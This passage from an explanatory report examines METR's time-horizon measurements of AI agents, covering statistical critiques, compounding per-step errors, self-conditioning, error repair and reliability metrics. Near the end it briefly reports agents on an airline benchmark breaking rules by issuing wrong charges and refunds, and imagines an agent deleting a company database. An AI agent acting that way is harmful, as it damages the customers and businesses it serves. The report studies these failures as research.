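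Witkin had predicted that uncertainty in the human times, which METR's intervals leave out, would be enormous. Including it in the reanalysis widened the intervals by only 14%, because independent errors on different tasks largely cancel when a curve combines many tasks. An error in the same direction across tasks would not cancel, and could put the horizons themselves off by a factor of 2.3.

This answers most of the complaints about human times well, but it doesn't settle the question of errors that grow with task length. If stronger people did the harder tasks, a bias ErnestScribbler could not test, long tasks would look too short. The bias Witkin describes would make them look too long, and nobody knows which bias is larger.

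Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, suggests that the recent speed-up could also be misleading because METR's suite combines two very different collections of tasks. Nearly all the tasks under a minute are single steps, and nearly all the longer ones are small projects from HCAST. A project requires many steps in a row to go right, so it separates good agents from slightly worse ones more sharply. Agents that improved at a constant rate would then seem to speed up as they moved from the single steps to the projects. Lewis finds that scores start to rise faster at about the point where the single-step tasks run out.

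Lewis thinks the ECI may have the same problem, because many new benchmarks for mathematics, coding and reasoning appeared in 2024, at the same time as reasoning models. In his analysis, the newer benchmarks separate models about one and a half times as sharply as the older ones. WeirdML, the only benchmark on which Epoch AI saw no acceleration, separates them less sharply, as we would expect if his explanation were correct. If he is right, the accelerations in the time horizon and the ECI don't confirm each other, because both measures could have the same flaw.

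Lewis says the evidence is far from conclusive, and the timing is a weak point. The single-step tasks take at most 30 seconds, and GPT-4 already had a horizon of about four minutes in early 2023, a year before the faster trend began. His explanation would weaken the forecast of superexponential growth more than the others, because it implies that agents only seemed to accelerate in 2024. Someone extrapolating METR's scale for another year should still use the faster rate, since that is how quickly horizons have grown on project-like tasks.

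The choice of how to define the horizon can change the trend far more than the data can. *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* points out that people also fail more often on longer tasks, and defines the horizon as the longest task on which a model is still more reliable than METR's human workers. This measure doubled every 1.9 months over a period in which METR's doubled every 6.8. It is also extremely unstable. One version of the post was titled *Claude now has a horizon of 444 billion minutes(!)*, which is more than 800,000 years, but Claude Opus 4.5's horizon on this measure would be 36 minutes if well-motivated people could do about twice as well on the longest tasks. METR's fixed 50% threshold is arbitrary, but it avoids that kind of instability.

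### What human time measures

In *The latest AI scaling graph* (2025), Marcus and the computer scientist Ernest Davis praise METR's tasks but call the graph's vertical axis arbitrary. The time people take to count the words in a passage depends mostly on its length, while the time they take to answer a question depends on what they know and what they can look up. They think one could assemble two reasonable sets of such tasks, one taking humans 30 seconds on average and the other 20 minutes, and GPT-4 would succeed half the time on both. They also ask where songwriting would go on that axis, since Bob Dylan wrote some songs in an afternoon and Leonard Cohen worked on "Hallelujah" for years.

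METR can reply that human time did predict the models' success on its own tasks, with an R² of 0.83. Without the single-step tasks, R² falls to about 0.5, although the slope of the fitted line barely changes. So human time is a decent guide to difficulty within METR's suite, with large exceptions, but it may not be one elsewhere. Kwa mentions a set of freelance software jobs on which OpenAI found no relationship between the price of a job and a model's success, and says he still doesn't know why.

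A satirical post called *METR Time Horizon 2.0*, unrelated to METR's real TH2, makes the point about task selection by applying the method to Microsoft Excel. On 23 tasks, Excel had a 50% horizon of 54 working weeks. A spreadsheet can replace a year of arithmetic by hand, but that doesn't mean it can do other year-long jobs. METR's tasks are much more varied, though Kwa acknowledges that their designers mostly choose tasks that models can't do yet but might in a year or two.

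Critics have also noticed that METR's elaborate calculation gives almost the same trend as each model's average score. In a hypothetical suite of 12 tasks that take people 1 minute, 2 minutes, 4 minutes and so on up to 34 hours, an agent that completes the seven shortest has a horizon of about 90 minutes. This is halfway, on a logarithmic scale, between the longest task it can do and the shortest it can't. If it learns to do one more, its horizon doubles to about three hours. Each further task doubles the horizon again, so a steady rise in the score becomes exponential growth in the horizon. In METR's suite, Lewis finds that each rise of six percentage points in the average score corresponds to about one doubling.

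The exponential trend is still an empirical result. The method doesn't force models to gain six points at regular intervals, and people's working times come from outside the test. If each gain had taken twice as long as the one before, the chart would have bent downwards. But the horizon mostly restates a model's average score on the suite in a more intuitive unit, so it contains less independent information than it seems to.

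### Equal multiples, unequal steps

Forecasters treat every doubling of the horizon as an equal step. In October 2026, Drew Nguyen and Fithian, statisticians at the University of California, Berkeley, tested that assumption on METR's 228 tasks and 26 AI systems.

They replaced the straight line in METR's formula for the log-odds of success with a flexible one:

log-odds of success = α − β × f(log t)

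Here α is the AI system's ability, t is the human time, and f converts human time into difficulty for AI. They made f a spline, a smooth curve built from short joined pieces, and required only that it never fall as tasks get longer. All 26 systems share the same f and β.

Their fuller model uses item-response theory, the statistics behind many school examinations, which jointly estimates each student's ability and each question's difficulty. A task's difficulty is made up of f(log t), an amount shared by similar tasks, and an amount specific to that task. The model also allows for repeated runs not being independent. If they were, an AI system would get the same result in every run on about 60% of its tasks, but in METR's data it does so on 83%. Eight runs on one task therefore provide much less information than one run on each of eight tasks.

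To check that the extra flexibility wasn't just fitting noise, the pair divided the task families into five groups, fitted the curves to four and predicted the results on the fifth. Both of their models predicted better than METR's type of curve on all 12 measures.

The fitted curve is nearly straight except between 2 and 30 minutes, where it is almost flat, which is why the step from 3 to 30 minutes was so easy. An agent could therefore extend its horizon from 4 to 15 minutes, almost two doublings, with very little improvement. Replacing the old curve with the new one changes the horizons of GPT-4-era models most, and some move outside METR's published intervals. For the strongest models, the two curves nearly coincide.

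The pair also plotted the ability scores, α, directly. After rescaling, the scores matched the logarithms of METR's published horizons almost perfectly, with an R² of 0.996. METR's chart therefore tracks ability, as its tasks measure it, very closely, and the flat stretch cannot have created the trend. The conversion of ability into human time goes wrong between 2 and 30 minutes.

Lewis would also question the ability scores, because he argues that no scale of AI ability has equal units, so a one-point gain can represent different amounts of improvement at different points on the scale. A student who gets six questions right out of ten isn't 50% better at mathematics than one who gets four. The distances between models on the ECI and on ability scores like α depend on an assumed curve, and a different curve would change them. Human time has real units, but Lewis suspects that it rises exponentially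 with difficulty for people too. A child may need weeks of study to solve a problem that takes a doctoral student an hour, but we wouldn't call the doctoral student hundreds of times more able.

Time horizons give odd results if they are read literally as ability. Claude Opus 4.5's horizon was 293 minutes and Claude Opus 4.6's was 719, so a single version update would have added more ability than all previous AI progress. Lewis is right that the chart can't show whether AI is becoming exponentially more intelligent. But a forecast of when agents will finish month-long software tasks depends on the conversion from ability to task length still holding for longer tasks, not on a scale of intelligence.

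### Beyond the measured range

METR's tasks in TH1.1 end at about 30 hours. Nguyen and Fithian see no reason why the roughly straight line relating task length to difficulty should continue beyond that, and they show a hypothetical curve that flattens and steepens again on longer tasks. The horizon would jump with little real improvement where the curve is flat, and stall where it is steep even as agents kept getting better.

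Cotra gives a reason to expect that, beyond some length, longer tasks will not be much harder for agents. Several people cannot usefully split the debugging of one failed test, because each action depends on the last. A month-long project is much easier to split, and a team usually finishes it sooner than one person would. If most long projects are collections of tasks that take a week or two, agents that can reliably do 80-hour tasks might manage projects of almost any size by dividing up the work. Cotra doubts that this will fully work, since dividing a six-month project precisely enough could itself take two months. Cunningham has proposed measuring a task's difficulty by how long a large team would need to finish it.

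Kwa notes that every task in METR's suite is self-contained, while most work that takes people months involves other people. No task in the suite could show whether an agent with a three-year time horizon can replace a person who gets regular feedback from a manager or one who works entirely alone.

Past data can't settle which growth curve agents will follow. In *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, from February 2026, Jonas Moss fitted four growth curves to the TH1.1 results. The curves fit the data equally well but gave very different forecasts. According to Kwa, changing one parameter in the AI Futures Project's model, which sets how superexponential growth will be, can move the predicted arrival of an Automated Coder from 2028 to 2050.

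TH2 adds longer tasks, but Kinniment and colleagues warn in the title of their November update that capabilities are "getting harder to measure". Someone who predicts a one-month horizon in September 2027 assumes that the 2.6 doublings between 27 and 167 hours will be about as hard as recent ones. The date moves to June 2028 if each doubling needs twice as much improvement, and to April 2027 if each needs half as much. To narrow that range, METR would need to measure human times on a good number of tasks between one and four working weeks long, because better statistics on existing tasks can't narrow it.

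## How accuracy on each step sets the length of task an agent can finish

The simplest explanation for why agents fail more often on longer tasks is that longer tasks have more steps, and each step is another chance to make a fatal mistake. A line or two of algebra then shows that a tiny gain in accuracy on each step can let an agent finish tasks many times longer. But this assumes that steps fail independently and that agents never repair a mistake, and neither is true of real agents.

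### The arithmetic of compounding

Suppose an agent gets each step right with probability p, whatever happened before, and any wrong step ruins the task. It gets through two steps with probability p × p, and through n steps with probability pⁿ. To find the number of steps at which its success rate falls to some level s, set pⁿ equal to s and take logarithms:

n = ln s / ln p

An agent that is 99% accurate on each step has a 50% chance of completing a task of ln 0.5 / ln 0.99, or about 69, steps. At 99.9% accuracy, that length rises to about 693 steps.

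| Accuracy on each step | Steps at 50% success | Steps at 80% success |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 7 | 2 |
| 99% | 69 | 22 |
| 99.5% | 138 | 45 |
| 99.9% | 693 | 223 |
| 99.99% | 6,931 | 2,231 |

When errors are rare, −ln p is almost equal to the error rate, 1 − p, so the task length an agent has even odds of finishing is roughly 0.693 / (1 − p) steps. Halving the error rate therefore doubles this length. Raising accuracy from 99% to 99.9% cuts the error rate to a tenth and so multiplies the length by ten, though someone comparing single answers might never notice the difference.

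People have drawn opposite conclusions from this formula. The computer scientist Yann LeCun made similar assumptions in a 2023 talk with a slide titled "Autoregressive LLMs are Doomed". If the error rate never changes, the chance of success does approach zero as tasks get longer. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) instead examines what happens when the error rate falls. A fall by the same proportion in each period is enough for task length to grow exponentially.

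At METR's latest doubling time of 3.6 months, the error rate per step would have to fall by about 90% a year. An agent that went from 99% to 99.9% accuracy in one year and to 99.99% in the next would gain 0.9 percentage points and then 0.09. A benchmark of single steps would look saturated, while the length of task the agent could finish grew tenfold each year. So flat scores on short questions are weak evidence that agents are about to stall. But the formula doesn't explain why errors should keep falling, so a forecaster needs a separate reason to expect that.

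In this model, predicting a ceiling on time horizons amounts to predicting that some errors will resist improvement. If most errors keep halving on schedule, but one step in 10,000 goes wrong for reasons that training can't remove, such as an ambiguous instruction, the error rate approaches 0.01% instead of zero. The length of task the agent has a 50% chance of finishing then approaches 6,931 steps. Over time, this length follows a logistic curve, as people who expect a slowdown predict.

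### A test of execution alone

Sinha and colleagues tested whether models could carry out a long series of easy steps without having to plan or know anything. They gave each model a dictionary of 100 common five-letter words, each paired with a whole number between −99 and 99. On each turn, the model received a word, looked up its number, added it to a running total and reported the new total. If "alarm" is 88 and "coach" is −31, the correct totals after those two words are 88 and 57. The task tests only execution, because the sequence of words serves as the plan and the dictionary holds all the necessary knowledge.

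The team measured task accuracy, the share of runs with no mistake so far, and turn accuracy, the share in which the model updated its previous total correctly, even if that total was already wrong. If steps were independent and equally hard, turn accuracy would stay flat while task accuracy fell.

The models tested came from the Qwen3 and Gemma3 families, had 4 billion to 32 billion parameters, and answered without writing out any reasoning. All but the two smallest were almost perfect on the first word. Yet even the best, Qwen3-32B, had made a mistake in more than half its runs within 15 turns, while a constant accuracy of 99% would have taken 69 turns to reach that point. Larger models kept going for longer, even though most of the smaller ones could also do a single step reliably. The models were also almost perfect at looking up numbers or adding pairs of numbers when they did only one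 of those. The mistakes came from having to keep a running total at the same time.

Turn accuracy fell as the runs went on, so the assumption of a constant p failed. Accuracy could have fallen because the input kept getting longer or because it increasingly contained the model's own mistakes. To separate these causes, the team rewrote the record of earlier turns so that a chosen share of the model's past answers was wrong, then measured its accuracy at turn 100. When the whole record was correct, accuracy was still lower than at the start, but the largest models, with over 200 billion parameters, showed hardly any drop. Accuracy fell further as the team put more errors into the record, even in larger models.

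Sinha and colleagues call this self-conditioning. They suggest it happens because language models learn to produce likely continuations of a text, and the likely continuation of a record full of mistakes is another mistake. To check for it in more realistic work, they read annotated failures from three agent benchmarks. They judged that something similar had occurred in roughly 20% of failures on GAIA, 33% on WebShop and 48% on ALFWorld, though they warn that judging whether a step in such tasks is correct is often subjective.

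#### What reasoning models changed

When Sinha and colleagues let the Qwen3 models reason before answering, self-conditioning disappeared. Accuracy at turn 100 stayed the same even when every earlier answer in the record was wrong. Reinforcement learning may have trained these models toward correct results rather than likely continuations. The models also worked out each turn without seeing their earlier reasoning. Telling models to recheck their previous total worked much less well, because the checks filled up the input and contained mistakes.

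Reasoning also let models do far more in a single turn. The team measured the most words each model could add up in one turn with at least 80% accuracy. Without reasoning, DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2 managed no more than six. With reasoning, Gemini 2.5 Pro managed 120, Claude 4 Sonnet 432 and GPT-5 2,176. If the steps were independent, GPT-5's result would imply one error in about 9,800 steps, and Claude's one in about 1,900.

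Even with reasoning, however, accuracy on a step still depends on the rest of the task. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, gave Qwen3-8B, with reasoning turned on, chains of 24 or 48 small calculations, each using the previous result. Each short chain was the first half of a long one. The model got the first 24 steps right in 697 of 800 runs when the task ended there, but in 573 of 800 when it continued to step 48. For OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, on chains of 48 and 96, the gap was 31.5 percentage points.

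On Qwen3-8B, most of the drop in accuracy came from the longer lists of numbers in the prompt, although they added only 144 tokens (the word fragments that models read). On gpt-oss-20b, the longer lists caused about half of the drop. These are small models doing arithmetic without tools, so the size of the effect may be a poor guide to its size in the best agents of late 2026. But the results show that an identical step can become harder because it is part of a longer task.

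Mittal (2026), in *How Fast Do Agents Rot?*, found a similar pattern within runs. Across nine models, average accuracy on each step fell from 58% in the first third of long runs to 44% in the last third. In one test, agents had to follow a hidden chain of links by calling a tool at each one. DeepSeek-V3 succeeded every time on chains of four, 67% of the time on chains of eight and 27% on chains of sixteen. If its accuracy on each step were constant, 67% on chains of eight would imply 82% on chains of four and 45% on chains of sixteen, so its success fell faster than constant accuracy predicts. Most of the nine models were small, and all are now old.

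The two teams disagree about whether showing a model less of its own history helps. It helped in the running-sum task, where the model needs only the last total, but it made success fall faster in Mittal's tests. Agents also act on an environment outside the conversation. *Cleaning an Agent's History Hurts When the World Still Holds the Error* (2026) notes that researchers established self-conditioning using artificial histories and no environment. If an agent has corrupted a file, deleting the mistake from its history doesn't repair the file, and may leave the agent unaware of the damage.

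### Ord's half-life

METR's tasks don't come divided into numbered steps, so the formula can't be applied to them directly. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, used human working time in place of steps. His model sets a constant hazard rate, meaning that an agent which hasn't failed so far is always equally likely to fail in the next minute of human work. The chance of success on a task of length t is then

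success = 2^(−t / h)

where h is the 50% time horizon. Ord calls h the agent's half-life, because success halves with every additional h of task length, just as a radioactive sample halves in every half-life. This answers a natural question about time horizons, which is why an agent that can do a day's work can't simply do it twice. If it has a 50% chance of getting through Monday's work and the same chance with Tuesday's, it has only a 25% chance of getting through both.

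The model predicts the horizon at any other success rate from the 50% horizon alone. The 80% horizon should be about 1/3 (0.32) as long as the 50% horizon, the 99% horizon 1/70 as long, and the 90% and 99.9% horizons 1/7 and 1/700 as long. Ord used the seven-month doubling time of early 2025 to estimate that agents would reach 80% success on tasks of a given length about a year after they reached 50%, and 99% about four years after. If the horizon doubles every 3.6 months, those delays shrink to about six months and just under two years.

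Judged by eye, Ord's curve fitted METR's early data about as well as METR's own curve, with one adjustable number instead of two. He considered the match suggestive and asked for a proper statistical comparison. He also noticed that the human workers in METR's data didn't fit the pattern. They succeeded about half the time on tasks of an hour and a half, so at a constant hazard they should have succeeded on only 6% of twelve-hour tasks, but they succeeded on more than 20%. Ord suggested that people may be better at correcting earlier mistakes, or that the average may have combined workers of very different ability.

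#### Hamilton's Weibull curve

In January 2026, Gus Hamilton compared METR's data with a more flexible curve, the Weibull, which engineers use to describe how machine parts fail. It adds a second number, the shape k:

success = 2^(−(t / h)^k)

When k is 1, the hazard is constant, as in Ord's model. When k is above 1, the hazard rises as the task goes on, as it does for a part that wears out. When k is below 1, the hazard falls, so an agent that has survived the early stages becomes less likely to fail in each further minute.

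Hamilton found a shape below 1 for every model. In February, Ord accepted this result in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* and gave up the assumption of a constant hazard. He wrote that a curve with an extra adjustable number will always fit better, but that it was convincing that every model came out below 1 by a statistically significant margin. Most of the models' estimates were around 0.6, compared with 0.37 for people.

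For the same 50% horizon, a lower shape parameter k means more success on tasks longer than the horizon and less on shorter ones. On tasks four times as long as the horizon, an agent would succeed 6% of the time with k at 1, 20% with k at 0.6 and 31% with k at 0.37, the human value. But the 99% horizon would be less than a thousandth of the 50% horizon with k at 0.6, compared with about a seventieth with k at 1.

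The curve's shape parameter hardly changed as models improved. Nearly all the progress came from changes in the other parameter, which lowered the hazard by the same factor at every point in a task. The longer online version of *Is There a Half-Life for the Success Rates of AI Agents?* explains that only this kind of improvement lengthens the horizons at all success rates equally. The pattern fits the nearly equal growth of METR's 50% and 80% horizons and gives no sign that agents are approaching an unlimited horizon.

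### GPT-5 as an example

GPT-5 shows how much the choice of curve matters. Given its 50% horizon of 137 minutes, a constant hazard would put its 80% horizon at 0.32 × 137, or 44 minutes, but METR's fit gave only 25. To find the Weibull shape that passes through both of METR's figures, set success to 0.8, t to 25 and h to 137, and solve for k:

k = ln(0.322) / ln(25 / 137) ≈ 0.67

The same two figures also determine METR's logistic curve, whose slope β is about 0.81. The table shows what each of the three curves predicts for the same agent.

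| | Constant hazard | Weibull, k = 0.67 | METR's logistic curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success on 15-minute tasks | 93% | 85% | 86% |
| 80% horizon | 44 minutes | 25 minutes | 25 minutes |
| Success on 8-hour tasks | 9% | 20% | 26% |
| 99% horizon | 2 minutes | 14 seconds | 29 seconds |

The three columns differ widely at 99% reliability, and METR has too few short tasks to show which is right. When Hamilton fitted the Weibull and logistic curves separately, the logistic fitted slightly better overall, but the Weibull's 99% horizon was a twentieth as long as the logistic's. Ord concluded that horizons at 99% are deeply uncertain.

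Even the figure of 0.67 is imprecise. *tdko's shortform* gives METR's 95% intervals for GPT-5 as 1 to 4.5 hours at 50% success and 8 to 65 minutes at 80%. Ord's 44 minutes is well inside the second interval, so the GPT-5 results alone can't rule out a constant hazard. Hamilton's argument depends on many models deviating in the same direction.

### Does the hazard really fall during a task?

The hazard can fall over the course of a task even if agents don't become steadier as they work. Suppose an agent has a half-life of eight hours on the half of tasks that suit it well and one hour on the half that suit it badly. Its hazard is constant within every task, but the hazard measured across all the tasks together falls with time.

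| Task length | Actual average success | Constant-hazard prediction from the one-hour result |
|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 71% | 71% |
| 2 hours | 55% | 50% |
| 4 hours | 38% | 25% |
| 8 hours | 25% | 6% |

On eight-hour tasks, the agent fails almost all of the ones it is poorly suited to, and nearly all its successes come from the rest. Its average success rate falls more and more slowly as tasks get longer, and a Weibull curve fitted to it would have a shape parameter below 1.

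Ord raised this possibility in a 2025 footnote, and Zhao has since proved how general it is. A METR curve with a β of 1 or less could always come from a mixture of tasks that each have a constant hazard. GPT-5's curve, with a β of about 0.81, is one of these. A Weibull fit gives only a lower limit on the true shape inside each task, so a measured shape of 0.67 is compatible with a true shape of 0.67, 1 or 2. Hamilton's curve is still a reasonable summary of how success varies with task length, but it can't show what happens as an agent works.

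Repeated runs give more information because, under a constant hazard, an agent should be as likely to complete an hour-long task twice as to complete a two-hour task of the same kind once. Zhao made this comparison with METR's data and found no clear sign of a falling hazard for any model. For nine of the ten leading agents in TH1.1, both runs succeeded more often than they would under a constant hazard, which suggests a rising hazard. This result disappeared for all ten when Zhao used only tasks with measured human times. The comparison also assumes that the first hour of a long task is no harder than an hour-long task, and Zhao's experiment with the chains of calculations shows that this can be false.

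Records of whether an agent is still on course at fixed points within a task would help settle the matter, but METR's results show only how each run ended. If the hazard rises because the task is long, dividing the work should help. When Zhao gave Qwen3-8B the second half of a chain as a separate task, starting from the correct midpoint, its error rate fell back to the level of a short chain. In a real workflow, a person or program would first have to check that the midpoint was correct.

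If agents mostly fail because some tasks require things they can't do, dividing the work would help much less, and average step accuracy would be a poor guide to the length of task they can finish. For example, an agent that makes no errors on four tasks out of five but gets only 95% of steps right on the fifth has an average step accuracy of 99%. The formula gives it a 37% chance of completing a 100-step task, but it would complete about 80% of such tasks. GPT-5's all-or-nothing results on many tasks around its horizon are consistent with this explanation.

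### When agents repair their mistakes

The basic formula treats every error as fatal, although agents often notice a failed command or a wrong click and try something else. If an agent makes an error on a share e of its steps and repairs a share r of those errors, only e × (1 − r) of its steps do lasting damage. For small error rates, the length at even odds becomes

n ≈ 0.693 / (e × (1 − r))

An agent that errs on 1% of steps and repairs none of its errors has a 50% chance of finishing a 69-step task. If it repairs half its errors, the task length at which it has the same chance rises to 138 steps, and if it repairs 90%, to 693. Repairing 99% instead of 90% would multiply the length by ten again. The time horizon can therefore grow quickly even if the agent's accuracy on first attempts at each step hardly changes. According to *Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026), METR attributes the growth in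 time horizons mainly to better reliability and error recovery.

*When to Intervene?* (Duan, Jia et al., 2026) measured how often agents repair errors without help. Two language models marked possible errors in 1,259 recorded runs, and three researchers checked every one. In computer-use tasks, such as editing spreadsheets, the agents repaired 54.8% of 1,202 errors, usually within about two steps. On a separate set of web tasks, they repaired 32.8% of 201 errors.

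The share of errors repaired rose from 45.6% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 65.9% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. By the formula, that alone would let the newer model finish tasks 1.6 times as long. The newer model also made about half as many errors per run, so its unrepaired errors fell from about 1.05 per run to 0.35. Fewer errors contributed somewhat more to the threefold drop than better repair did. The comparison covers only one pair of models, both now old, but it shows fewer errors and better repair working together.

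Agents in the study completed 60% of tasks when they repaired every error, 18% when they repaired some and 21% when they repaired none. Repairing only some errors was apparently no better than repairing none, much as the formula assumes. But about one in five runs with an unrepaired error still succeeded. Many runs also failed even though the agent had repaired every error the researchers found.

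After an agent had repaired one error, it repaired 76% of later errors of the same type, compared with 47.5% of errors of other types. The agent may have reused what had worked, or some types of error may be easy to repair. Either way, a record of a mistake and its correction may affect a model differently from the uncorrected mistakes that Sinha and colleagues inserted.

An agent has to notice a mistake before it can repair it. In *ASIWorld* (2026), a test set in a simulated survival game, every agent that began to starve eventually found food, and every agent whose building site the game rejected found a valid one. The agents did much worse when no error message prompted them. They prepared incompletely and overlooked details in instructions they had read much earlier.

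Long tasks may make such silent errors harder to catch. *LongDS-Bench* (2026), a test of extended data analysis, found that agents took 4.3 fewer steps per request late in a task than early on. Some of this drop probably came from efficient reuse of earlier work, but the agents also seemed to explore and check less, which leaves early mistakes in place.

Silent errors limit how much better repair can lengthen the tasks an agent can finish. Suppose an agent errs on 1% of steps and one in ten of those errors gives no sign. Even if it repairs all the others, it has only about a 50% chance of finishing a 693-step task. To finish longer tasks at the same rate, it would have to make fewer silent errors or learn to look for them without being prompted.

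## Whether agents are becoming dependable as fast as they are becoming capable

An agent with an 80% success rate may be selective or erratic. A selective agent completes the same four tasks out of five every time and always fails the fifth, while an erratic agent can do all five but fails each on one attempt in five. A user can give the selective agent its four tasks and do the fifth by hand, but has to supervise the erratic agent on every task. The success rate also doesn't measure how much harm a failure does. A script that stops with an error message wastes a few minutes, while an agent that deletes a database may destroy a company's records.

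A single success rate combines whether an agent can solve a task at all, whether it does so every time, and whether people can foresee its failures or limit the damage. The evidence of rapid progress is much stronger for the first than for the other two.

### Once in eight tries, or eight times out of eight

Researchers use pass@k for the chance that an agent succeeds at least once in k tries, and pass^k for the chance that it succeeds in all of them. If the agent succeeds with probability p on each try, and the tries are independent,

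pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k and pass^k = p^k

An agent that succeeds on 90% of tries is practically certain to succeed at least once in eight, but has only about a 43% chance (0.9⁸) of succeeding all eight times. The first probability, pass@8, matters to a mathematician who needs one correct proof and can recognise it, while the second, pass^8, matters to an airline that wants the same refund rule applied to eight customers.

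For a whole benchmark, researchers compute these figures for each task and then average them. Putting the average success rate into the formulas gives the wrong answer because p varies between tasks. For example, among tasks near its time horizon, GPT-5 always solved about a third, never solved about a third, and sometimes solved the rest. Suppose it succeeded half the time on the last group. The table compares that pattern with an agent that has a 50% chance of solving each task.

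| | 50% on every task | GPT-5's pattern |
|---|---|---|
| Success on one try | 50% | 50% |
| At least one success in eight (pass@8) | 99.6% | 66.5% |
| Eight successes in eight (pass^8) | 0.4% | 33.5% |

GPT-5's results were far more repeatable than a 50% success rate would suggest if attempts were independent, and retries would have helped it far less. In practice, attempts are rarely independent, because whatever caused one failure is usually still there the next time. For example, an agent that misreads an ambiguous instruction will probably misread it again.

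### Growth at 80% success

Epoch AI has pointed out that the length of a horizon depends heavily on how much reliability a user needs. If agents were becoming dependable more slowly than they were becoming capable, the 80% horizon should be growing more slowly than the 50% horizon. Over the long run, the two have grown at almost the same rate, with doubling times of 6.8 and about 6.5 months, and METR calls the trends "very similar". According to tdko, GPT-5 raised the best 50% horizon from 110 minutes to 137 and the best 80% horizon from 20 minutes to 25, a gain of about 25% each.

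It is less clear what has happened since then. The next table gives METR's estimates as first published, using TH1.1 for GPT-4 and Claude Opus 4.6 and TH1 for the other two models.

| Model | 50% horizon | 80% horizon | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 4 minutes | 37 seconds | 6 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet (February 2025) | 59 minutes | 15 minutes | 4 |
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | 2 hours 17 minutes | 25 minutes | 5 |
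| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 14 hours 30 minutes | 1 hour 3 minutes | 14 |

Between GPT-4 and Claude Opus 4.6, the 50% horizon doubled about every 4.5 months and the 80% horizon about every 5.2 months. Even at this slower rate, the 80% horizon grew a hundredfold in under three years. Progress at 50% has sped up since 2024, with the horizon doubling every 89 days by METR's estimate. *The METR Chart and Exponential AI Progress*, an explainer for policymakers from early 2026, describes the speed-up as more ambiguous at 80%.

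The ratio of 14 may overstate the change. METR (2026) later corrected the mistake that had made its success curves too shallow, which lowered the model's 50% horizon to 12 hours. That alone would cut the ratio to about 11.

Kwa warns in a note for METR (2026) that an agent's 80% horizon can also fall when the agent gets better at very long tasks, because METR's curve can't fit short and long tasks separately. Real results can be uneven enough for this to matter. Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded on about a quarter of the tasks of two to four hours, but about half of those of four to sixteen hours.

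From Claude 3.7 Sonnet to GPT-5, the best 80% horizons were between 15 and 25 minutes, within a range of task lengths where Nguyen and Fithian found that longer tasks were hardly any harder for AI. The growth of these horizons over that period is therefore weak evidence about whether agents became more dependable.

Researchers also disagree about how long the 80% horizon is. In *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, Moss distinguishes success on a task of average difficulty for its length from average success over all tasks of that length. Suppose an agent succeeds 99% of the time on an easy ten-minute task, 80% on a medium one and 10% on a hard one. Its average over the three is 63%, well below its 80% on the medium task. Using the average over all tasks, Moss estimated Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 80% horizon at 48 seconds, compared with METR's 15 minutes.

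A statistician who works with METR replied that another statistical model, with the same definition, gave 80% horizons about twice as long as METR's for the best recent systems. This reanalysis and Moss's differ by a factor of roughly twenty for recent systems, most likely because Moss included tasks whose human times METR had only estimated, so errors in those times looked like differences in difficulty.

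Moss thinks the choice of definition shifts forecasts by no more than about a year, because it does not change the growth rate. But on Moss's own exponential curve, the forecast date for month-long tasks at 80% success shifts by 20 months, from February 2029 to October 2030.

METR expects the same trend at higher success rates, but checking that at 99% would take many more short tasks, and it is hard to design these and to measure reliably how long people take on them. An agent would have to complete about 300 independent tasks without a single failure for us to be 95% confident that its success rate was above 99%. Repeating a few tasks many times would be a poor substitute, because runs on the same task tend to end the same way.

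### Measuring reliability separately from success

In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tried to measure agents' dependability independently of their success rates. The Princeton team tested 15 models that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic released between early 2024 and mid-2026, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7.

The agents worked on two benchmarks. GAIA has 165 assistant tasks that involve web browsing, file handling and multi-step reasoning. In τ-bench, an agent plays an airline's customer service representative and can change bookings or issue refunds. The team used only 26 of τ-bench's 50 airline tasks because other researchers had found errors in the remaining 24.

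Every agent attempted each task five times under identical conditions. The team then reworded the instructions in five ways, changed the format of data and tools, and made tools fail at random with 20% probability. It also asked the agents to rate their confidence after they finished. It used the results to compute twelve scores in four groups.

| Property | What the scores cover |
|---|---|
| Consistency | Whether repeated runs end the same way, follow similar steps and cost similar amounts |
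| Robustness | How much of an agent's accuracy survives faulty tools, changed formats and reworded instructions |
| Predictability | Whether stated confidence matches the success rate and is higher for successes than for failures |
| Safety | How often an agent breaks rules, such as verifying a customer's identity, and how serious the violations are |

The overall reliability score averages the first three groups. The team reports safety separately, because an average could hide a rare catastrophe.

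Over 24 months of releases, accuracy rose much more than overall reliability, which improved moderately on τ-bench and barely on GAIA. Agents often failed on tasks they had already solved, and smaller models were frequently at least as consistent as larger ones. One proposed explanation is that larger models know more ways to approach a problem, so their behavior varies more between runs. Most agents coped well with broken tools, but many lost accuracy when a request was reworded.

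The results on confidence matter most to people deciding which of an agent's tasks to check. An agent is well calibrated if its confidence matches its success rate. An agent that assigns 90% confidence to each of 100 tasks and fails ten is perfectly calibrated, but its user still has to check all 100 to find the failures. If it had assigned low confidence to 20 tasks that included all ten failures, the user could have checked only those 20.

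Rabanser and colleagues distinguish calibration, how well an agent estimates how often it fails, from discrimination, how well it can tell which attempts fail. Calibration improved noticeably in recent models. Discrimination generally improved on τ-bench but not on GAIA's open-ended tasks, where some of the newest models did worse. The newest models also broke far fewer rules on τ-bench, where wrong charges and refunds were the most common violation.

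The headline result is easy to overread, because an agent's outcome consistency score can fall as the agent improves. The score for a task is (2p − 1)², where p is the share of the five runs that succeed. An agent scores 1 if it always succeeds or always fails, and 0.36 if it succeeds in four runs out of five. An agent that goes from never solving a task to solving it four times out of five therefore loses almost two thirds of its score, although its user is plainly better off. Its chance of five successes in a row rises from zero to about 33%.

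That is a fair way to isolate repeatability, which was the team's aim. But small gains on this scale can accompany large gains in pass^k, the chance of doing a job correctly on all k attempts, which is closer to what most users want to know. The evidence is also limited in places. The team used only 26 τ-bench tasks, so each one counts for almost four percentage points, and it used only one scaffold for each benchmark.

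### Answers without written reasoning

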